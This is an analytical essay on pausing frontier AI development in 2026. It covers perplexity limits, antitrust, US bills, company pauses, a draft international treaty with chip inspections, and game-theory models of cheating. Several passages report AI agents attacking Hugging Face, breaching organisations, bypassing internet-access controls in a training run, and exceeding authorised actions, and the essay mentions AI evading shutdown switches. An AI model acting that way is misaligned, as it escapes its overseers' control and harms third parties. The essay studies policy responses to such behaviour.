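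OpenAI proposed measuring the thresholds with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had explained the idea on 22 November. A language model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its score for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its log-perplexity is the average score over the whole text. Better predictors score lower. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the figures OpenAI published for a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began consistently solving long-open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37 per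 cent at a score of 0.99 to about 47 per cent at 0.76.

The advantage of this measure for a pause is that engineers can compute it repeatedly during pretraining, so a company could watch the score approach the ceiling and halt the run there. With a test of dangerous skills, the company might learn that a model was over the limit only after training had finished.

The disadvantages are serious, though. Developers use different test texts and cut text into tokens differently, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.76 at Google, and outsiders cannot check a score based on OpenAI's private code. Pachocki also admits that perplexity misses gains from later techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay just above the agreed score while raising capability through reinforcement learning. For this reason, OpenAI also wants other evaluations, but the agreement would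 then need a rule for combining them and would lose the simplicity of a single number.

Pachocki wanted developers to stay behind the first limit until their ability to monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". One example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to the Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The essay by Altman and Brockman a week later did not settle these questions. It gives governments no particular role, names no starting limit and provides no penalty, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

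The two plans overlap, and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. OpenAI's plan could work among companies that all want to stop and only need to know where and when, but it includes no way to stop a company that would gain by continuing. Under Amodei's plan, a regulator could block that company's training, but a legislature would have to act first.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

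OpenAI's plan also raises an antitrust problem. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival developers agreed to delay their next models or cap their quality, customers would wait longer or get worse products, which is close to what the law is meant to prevent.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for conspiring to delay pollution-control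 technology, and the companies settled.

Not every joint effort is illegal. Companies may lobby together for a law that would bind them all, and courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against the harm to competition. A developer may also stop on its own for any reason. The legal risk arises when one company stops on condition that another does. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against the advertising company Valassis, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to offer its main rival a truce in a price war. A developer that publicly offered to pause if its competitors did would be making a similar offer, about output rather than price. This is a problem because such an offer is the obvious first move in the assurance game.

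Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the coordination most useful for pacing was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for agreements on safety thresholds. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A law requiring a waiting period would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another.

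So the law favours Amodei's route over OpenAI's. It also gives consolidation less of an advantage than one might expect, because a merger of leading developers would need antitrust approval too, and a government willing to approve the merger could more easily approve a narrow agreement to pause.

### What Washington has offered

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and although Trump described it as morally binding, nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei sees it as support for steps like his embedded evaluators, which is reasonable, since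 an auditor could reveal that a company had broken its own rules. But a company could withdraw without legal penalty, so the accord leaves the payoffs in the table roughly unchanged.

In a June executive order, the government had also relied on consent, asking developers for early access to new models for up to 30 days before release. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) says that an earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review period, which the administration dropped in May after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta lobbied against it. If that is right, Musk helped defeat a mild delay to releases four months before he posted that "Dario is right". He may have changed his mind after the Hugging Face attack. Still, a company's public support for slowing down is poor evidence of what it will accept in a binding text.

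Bills in Congress went further. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its conduct posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties, which the payoff table lacked. But the condition would be hard to meet in time, because officials would have to show that catastrophe was near, while Amodei's thresholds would stop a developer as soon as its safeguards were inadequate for its model's abilities. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep working methods for shutting down advanced systems, which would help in an emergency but would not slow training.

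In September the prospects looked poor. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The midterm elections may have changed that. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Some of the pressure comes from people who think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, and Casar repeated that demand in response to Amodei's November essay (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

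### The stops of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have before it develops AI further. It had committed Anthropic to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A commitment to pause therefore remained mainly for situations in which pausing would harm the company least.

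The next pauses followed the July attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest danger level in its safety policy. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

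On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, so the pause stopped some of the most dangerous kinds of practice while the rest of training continued.

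OpenAI made its broadest pause in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had further safeguards. In a November essay it described the pause as having a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. The pause had ended at least in part by late November, by which time OpenAI had assessed a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and rated it High for self-improvement.

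Two companies also held models back from customers. Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he suggested that the industry did not need to slow down. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

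In the autumn, Anthropic slowed down again. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by then. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, it also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Dozens of technical staff moved from capability teams to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and the company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls the set of measures that includes the delay and the 14-day wait experiments, not permanent commitments.

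Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which is unsympathetic to Amodei's plans. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on one index of coding ability. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs" of recursive self-improvement. The releases were of finished models, so they do not show what Google was training in November, but nothing in the sequence suggests that Google was slowing down because its rivals had.

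### Whether competitors can stop

Competing companies can stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when each halted work on training at least twice in 2026 while rivals were close behind. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models. The September pause covered almost everything OpenAI's best models did.

However, these stops were easier to achieve than the kind the argument for consolidation is about. Most followed a visible failure, such as an agent escaping its restrictions, and a company may have strong practical reasons to halt a system it has just lost track of. Each company chose the scope of its own pause and when to end it. The stops with known lengths lasted weeks. Nobody has yet tried to get several developers to stop at the same threshold for months without a publicly visible failure.

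OpenAI's handling of Astra is the closest example so far of a company policy being tested at a threshold. In August the company restricted work on the model because it might have reached the Critical level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had, and two days later it began giving customers access, with the strongest hacking abilities reserved for a small group. A defender of company policies can say that this is how a threshold should work, since OpenAI paused, added safeguards and continued. A critic can reply that OpenAI judged its own safeguards, less than four weeks after it first raised the concern, when it had a product ready to sell. Both descriptions fit the facts, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company judge the safeguards.

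It is also unclear whether one company's pause encouraged another's. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and Anthropic delayed pretraining two months after OpenAI's broad pause, though it gave reasons of its own. Google's releases could mean that it expects to gain by continuing alone, or equally that it had no way to know how much its rivals had really stopped. OpenAI complained of the same uncertainty in November, saying that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Better verification would help only if Google continued because of this uncertainty.

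Anthropic's 14-day wait is more informative, because it can be compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He has said that the company may lengthen its own wait over time. Part of the gap could be because it is hard for Anthropic to work without its best model while it experiments with the rule. But competition is the most likely explanation for the bulk of it. If so, Anthropic is willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter as long as it would accept under a law that also bound its rivals.

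Rivals could not have predicted even that much from Anthropic's written policy. In February the company dropped its promise to pause even without a significant lead, and in November it delayed pretraining although it had no such lead. It is encouraging that Anthropic acted more cautiously than it had committed to, but rivals could have better anticipated its behaviour from a rule that it could not rewrite on its own.

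## The case for a pause by international agreement

A waiting period enacted by Congress would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not a developer in China, and slowing only one country could make things worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind it during the period when AI systems take over AI research. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI, is 80 per cent. In another scenario, the leader has to do its research with models some months old, much as it would under Amodei's waiting period, while the follower keeps racing. The leader's own models become less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the total risk rises to 87 per cent because the delay comes late and lets the follower catch up when the models are most dangerous. Gan built the simulation around the AI Futures Project's guess that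 an unrestrained leader would run a 75 per cent risk, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size.

A full stop by the leader alone worked better. When the leader paused for 12 months and continued its safety research, the risk fell to 29 per cent, but by then the follower had caught up. When both countries paused for 12 months, the risk was hardly lower, at 27 per cent. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, and after a 24-month joint pause the risk was 7 per cent. That figure assumes that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk is 79 per cent after a 24-month joint pause, against 99 per cent in a race.

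Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI estimate, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect that if only the United States and China paused, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft treaty would have the two countries lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, without requiring them to build anything together. Private owners would keep their data centres and could still sell access to existing models, while governments would share a set of limits and the means of checking them.

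### What the draft treaty forbids

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It sets two main limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing.
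- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, so that nobody can evade the ban by improving an old one. The main limit is deliberately below the frontier and would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit FLOP instead and leave a margin for error.

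A fixed limit would weaken every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. On past trends, the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about a twenty-seventh of that in three years. The draft therefore lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the change needs approval from the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

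Lowering the limits would eventually stop working. The draft requires governments to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. At the same rate of progress, that cut-off would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong. One invention could also use up years of margin at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

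The draft also bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many small sites. This ban is its most intrusive provision and the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues count on the field being small, with about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But Scher and colleagues concede in the draft's commentary that a few people with ordinary hardware might pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed.

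### Finding the chips and catching a cheat

Verification is easier for chips than for ideas. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a larger cluster. At half capacity, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just under the cut-off could therefore manage a small experiment, but an illegal run would take impractically long. Each country would have 120 days to register its larger clusters and put them in declared sites.

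New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Old chips are harder to track. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be very difficult to find.

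At each declared site, inspectors would check that the chips were running finished models instead of training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the operator's declared work. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster links than serving customers does. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

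A country that suspected another of running a secret programme could request a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection, so at first either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The accused country would also have to approve the inspectors. These approval rules leave a serious gap, because the treaty's two main parties distrust each other.

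The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country investigate with its own intelligence services and act on what it finds. The first responses would be sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a government could sabotage, seize or bomb the data centres of a country trying to build superintelligence, and the other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. The two great powers could already impose these final penalties on each other, but the treaty would give them earlier warning and a shared definition of cheating.

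### Why the draft's advocates would not wait

Amodei sees little value in a pause before models are capable enough to be worth studying, but Scher and colleagues would stop development before then. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. Delaying a pause also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres.

Their most practical reason is that inspection is easier before any dangerous model exists, because inspectors only have to prevent new training. Once one exists, they also have to control what it does. From outside the data centre, a model that is designing its successor may be hard to tell from one that is answering customers' questions. The draft includes no such controls, and its commentary says that monitoring them could become much harder, or even impossible, as models improve.

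In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously able to speed up AI research much by themselves. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests this has changed, so a treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls from the start. This supports the claim that delay makes a pause harder to enforce. It does not show that enforcement has become impossible, and the same models can now do some of the safety research that a pause is for.

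The draft's advocates doubt that such help will be enough. Early human-level systems might be unable to solve the alignment problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be trustworthy, or people would need a way to get honest work out of untrustworthy ones. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on either possibility. If they are right, a short pause at the threshold may end before the problem is solved, though an early and very long pause would give up a great deal for little benefit if they are wrong.

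### Treaties that include a joint laboratory

Some proposed treaties would allow work above the limit, but only in one place. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. The lowest limit it lists, from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is 10²¹ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, or 10,000 times as much. Under the paper's own proposed treaty, national AI safety institutes would audit developers above a set limit and could order a pause, which is closer to Amodei's domestic plan than to a ban.

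Other proposals add a joint laboratory. A treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge would let only an international Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would cap the laboratory at 2.5 × 10²⁵, 250 times the limit for everyone else. Miotti and Wasil would give a Multinational AGI Consortium sole permission to work above 10²⁴ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors base their limits on judged risk instead of FLOP. Their joint laboratory would take over above a "tolerable" level of risk, and it would have to stop at an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

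These designs combine a pause with a single project. Every national developer stops at the threshold, and one joint laboratory continues past it. But the treaty is what stops the national developers, and it needs the same chip registration and inspections as a treaty without a laboratory. Countries able to make a joint laboratory the only developer above the threshold could also agree to have none.

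The laboratory gives governments a reason to stay in the treaty. A government that expects a share of new medicines and other benefits loses less by stopping its own companies, and safety researchers can study more capable models than any outside the laboratory. The laboratory also creates a new breakout risk, because its scientists would learn better training methods and could take them home. A country that then decided to cheat would need fewer chips. This risk is a reason to delay the laboratory, and Scher and colleagues mention a jointly monitored project only as a possible condition for ending the halt they propose.

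### Why a pause becomes harder to enforce

Breakout also gets easier with time, even if both countries keep their promises. In Gan's model, the follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying accounts for 81 per cent of its early progress. When the leader stops, the follower has less to copy, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the follower secretly broke a joint pause on the day the pause began, the leader would have those 12 months to find out and restart.

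The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, but the leader has less and less time to defend its lead because both countries go on buying chips. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A country that starts cheating after a year of pausing can therefore do research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. It catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12, or in 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

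To find when this undermines the agreement, Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one breaks out while the other waits, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the payoff table when continuing alone scored 4. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and each country pays 27*m* for the inspectors.

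Suppose the cheater needs *w* months to catch up. The chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e^(−*mw*). If they find the programme, the rival restarts and both countries get the racing payoff of 1. Three steps then give the shortest *w* at which the agreement can hold:

1. Cheating is worth 1 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) on average. This must not exceed the 2.5 from complying, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.
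2. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will spend at most 1.5 on inspections. That limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
3. With *m* at that limit, *w* must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time is 7.10 months if it cheats at month 18 and 5.74 months if it cheats at month 24. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9, enough inspection to deter cheating costs more than either country gains by pausing instead of racing. At month 24, inspection would cost 1.8 and leave each country with 0.7, less than it would get by racing.

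The lowest inspection rate that deters cheating only makes cheating no better than complying on average, and a cheater still has a 68 per cent chance of catching up before anyone finds out. If a government insisted on cutting that chance to 10 per cent from the first day, the inspection rate *m* would have to be ln(10)/12, or about 0.19. Inspections would then reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

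The 18.9 months also depends heavily on how dangerous the governments think a race would be. Gan assumes that they expect a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both race and 10 per cent if both pause. A country values surviving with half the control over AI at 3 and subtracts 0.8 for developing it. If the governments put the danger of a race at 30 per cent instead, racing is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.3, and the gain from a joint pause falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The same three steps then give a minimum *w* of ln(1.9/1.2) ÷ (1.2/27), or about 10.3 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that shortly before month six.

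If governments put the danger of a race at 45 per cent, the agreement holds until just before month 24, so some fear of a race helps. But above about 53 per cent, racing is worth less than waiting while the rival breaks out, which is worth 0.6. A government that caught a cheater would do better not to restart, and the cheater, knowing this, would not be deterred. Gan finds the same problem with the simulation's own 80 per cent risk. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

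Other assumptions matter as much. The agreement holds until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, and never begins if they cost twice as much. It also never begins if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower can then close the six-month gap in 4.4 months. An agreement between near equals needs cheaper inspections or a rule that a breakout counts as decisive only when it opens a long lead.

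Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a defeat. In the simulation, however, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause and restarts on schedule still finishes first. If finishing first is what matters, the follower gains little by cheating, and the agreement would be much sturdier than the 18.9-month figure suggests.

The countries could also slow the growth of a cheater's advantage. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council cap the yearly production of AI chips. If compute stopped growing and nobody found better algorithms, a cheater in the second year would have no advantage over one on the first day. Gan proposes committing both countries to the same verified safety research, which raises the value of pausing and extends the agreement to month 25.5. A pause of several years probably needs both the cap and the shared research. Plan A, a proposal by the AI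 Futures Project, has the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's example lasts without the shared research.

### How the pause would end

A pause that lasts long enough to be useful needs conditions for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares several by how well they track the danger, how easily the parties can check them, how much freedom they leave to each country, and whether earlier treaties used them. None does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies would spend the last months preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident, and good behaviour by limited models is weak evidence of how later models will behave. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best,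 but governments would have to agree on how much is enough.

The recommended limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the countries could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. This makes an agreement easier to sign, because countries can postpone the hardest question, which is when to relax the limits. But it also gives any country that wants the pause to end a reason to reject every proposal.

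A country could also leave after an extraordinary event with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so the members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues instead require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its larger clusters. They are more worried about a member leaving to race.

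Under Gan's model, four months' notice could be dangerously short if chips have piled up during the pause. The leader that restarts after a 36-month pause needs only 3.6 months to make progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause, so the notice period could be as long as the race that follows. The countries could prevent this by limiting chip production during the pause or by relaxing the training limit in small steps.

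Another possible condition for ending the pause is the creation of a global AI project. It is easy to tell whether such a project exists, and the countries could keep restricting the project while their own companies remained under the old limits. But the project might overpower the countries that created it, which gives them a reason not to create it, so the pause might never end. And if the treaty names a country that must take part, that country can prolong the pause by refusing.

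The draft treaty's commentary mentions that the United States and China could discourage withdrawal by installing switches that let either one permanently shut down the other's chips. Such switches might also make it harder for a joint project or its host country to dominate the other members, if the project ran only on chips that any major member could shut down. Each of those members could also stop development alone, which is the power that advocates of consolidation want. The safeguard would last only until the project had an AI system that could get around the switches.

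### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments have started to talk, but not about a pause. After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new dialogue would convene by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which agree that the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits and that there will be a channel for reporting incidents. The U.S. government calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The difference may be only in vocabulary, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but a treaty would need a common definition of what it restricts.

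On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen around a summit on 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

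None of these commitments limits training or requires either country to declare its chips or admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues list hotlines among the preparations governments could make before negotiating a treaty, so the incident channel is a start. It could help in an emergency such as the Hugging Face attack, if the government concerned knew about it and chose to call. But a hotline cannot show whether the other country has stopped training. The testing work may be more useful for a pause, because the two governments will need to measure a model's capabilities in the same way before they can agree on when to stop.

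## The case against stopping at all

The proposals for a waiting period, a treaty and a single project all assume that stopping at the right moment would be worthwhile. If it would not be, the ability to stop is not a reason to merge AI projects into one.

Few prominent critics of a pause would oppose one in all circumstances. Many object only to a pause by one company or one country. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. The next month Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Senator Bernie Sanders's office collected both remarks in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Like advocates of a single project, these critics think the problem is that rivals would carry on. Only someone who would turn down a pause that every developer joined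 rejects the basic premise of the argument for a single project.

### Handing the lead to someone worse

If only careful developers stop, the lead may pass to careless ones or, as Amodei fears most, to authoritarian governments. In November, in remarks that Common Dreams quoted, he opposed a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

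Zvi replied that the first reason seems to concern an American pause that China does not join. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and that the United States could manage this danger. He asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Zvi presumes Amodei would still refuse, in which case Amodei has to rely on the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe. Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of why Anthropic would notice if he were wrong.

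A joint pause would remove most of the objection about rivals. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire even if governments agreed to it. Some countries might cheat through covert programmes. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, with less oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. A national project might cause a similar shift to the military even without a pause.

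### What delay costs

Bostrom has also made the most detailed estimate of the harm done by waiting. He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, if it went well, would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability *x*, people would still gain life expectancy on average if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

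That is the break-even point for life expectancy, not a risk Bostrom recommends taking, and it depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also counts only people alive today. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and he notes that someone who gives them weight could accept very long delays.

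The formula also compares launching now with never launching, whereas a pause means launching later. Bostrom's models of timing therefore weigh deaths during the wait against the risk that safety research removes. He sets the yearly chance of dying at 2.5 per cent. If the chance of a safe launch is 80 per cent, a year's wait is worthwhile when it raises that chance to about 82 per cent. If the chance is only 20 per cent, raising it to 20.5 per cent is enough, which is why higher risks usually justify longer waits.

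This overstates the harm of a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 per cent of the 8.2 billion alive. That is less than a third of Bostrom's rate, because most people alive today will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, a year's wait only has to raise the chance of a safe launch from 80 to about 80.6 per cent to be worthwhile. But on his assumptions, a pause that achieved nothing would still be terrible. A six-month pause would lead to about 31 million deaths if superintelligence could have prevented them all.

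Bostrom concludes that developers should usually reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the actual system, and quickly for perhaps another year. After that, he thinks the gains would seldom justify the deaths that occur during the delay. His pause would delay deployment, though not necessarily development. Still, his argument for moving quickly requires that someone be able to pause at the threshold.

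Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom thinks older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they are more likely to die while waiting. Häggström is 58, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and age makes people want an earlier launch only if they expect it to go well.

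Waiting also prolongs other dangers that superintelligence might reduce. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as examples. He argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity's survival if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and to increase it otherwise.

Stopping would hurt customers mainly by giving them worse service. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under one policy, a developer spends 7.5 months only on safety research, then resumes development with 40 per cent of its compute still on safety. The risk falls to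 8 per cent. Customers lose about half the value of their AI services over two years but only 4.1 per cent over five, because the services become so much more valuable later. Under a stricter policy, the risk falls to 2 per cent, but customers receive nothing for the first two years and lose 13 per cent of the value over five. An ordinary pause, which lets customers keep using existing models, would be less disruptive at first. Gan does not estimate the monetary value of the losses from a catastrophe.

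Some of the promised benefits may not require more capable models. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall in November 2026, opposed a complete stall because of China but said Americans were entitled to ask which diseases AI had cured. He wants developers to devote at least 75 per cent of their compute to serving users instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He also wants the government to focus on cancer, which kills about 600,000 Americans a year. If present models are good enough for that work, which nobody has shown, a halt to self-improvement could bring cures sooner.

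### What the time would be used for

In 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months. Amodei thinks the call came too early to be useful. By contrast, he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His view has some historical support. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to examine and worked mostly on theory and small experiments.

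But a pause is useful for more than experiments on models. Governments could have used one in 2023 to write laws and work out how to inspect data centres, which Scher and colleagues think is easier before dangerous models exist. Even Amodei now wants time for public deliberation as well as research. His argument could also justify putting off a pause indefinitely, because next year's models will probably be more informative than this year's.

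Gan tested how much a developer gains by waiting for better models to study. In his scenario, the developer pauses for 12 months, moves its capability research compute to safety, and then continues at the old pace:

- If safety research is equally productive throughout, the best time to pause is immediately, when AI has just automated software engineering. The risk falls from 75 to 15 per cent.
- If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, pausing immediately is still best, because early discoveries protect every later model.
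- If half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete by the end, the best time is after about nine months. The risk is then 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

In this period, waiting until there are better models to study gains little, even under favourable assumptions. This doesn't refute the view Amodei held in 2023, when AI was far from automating software engineering.

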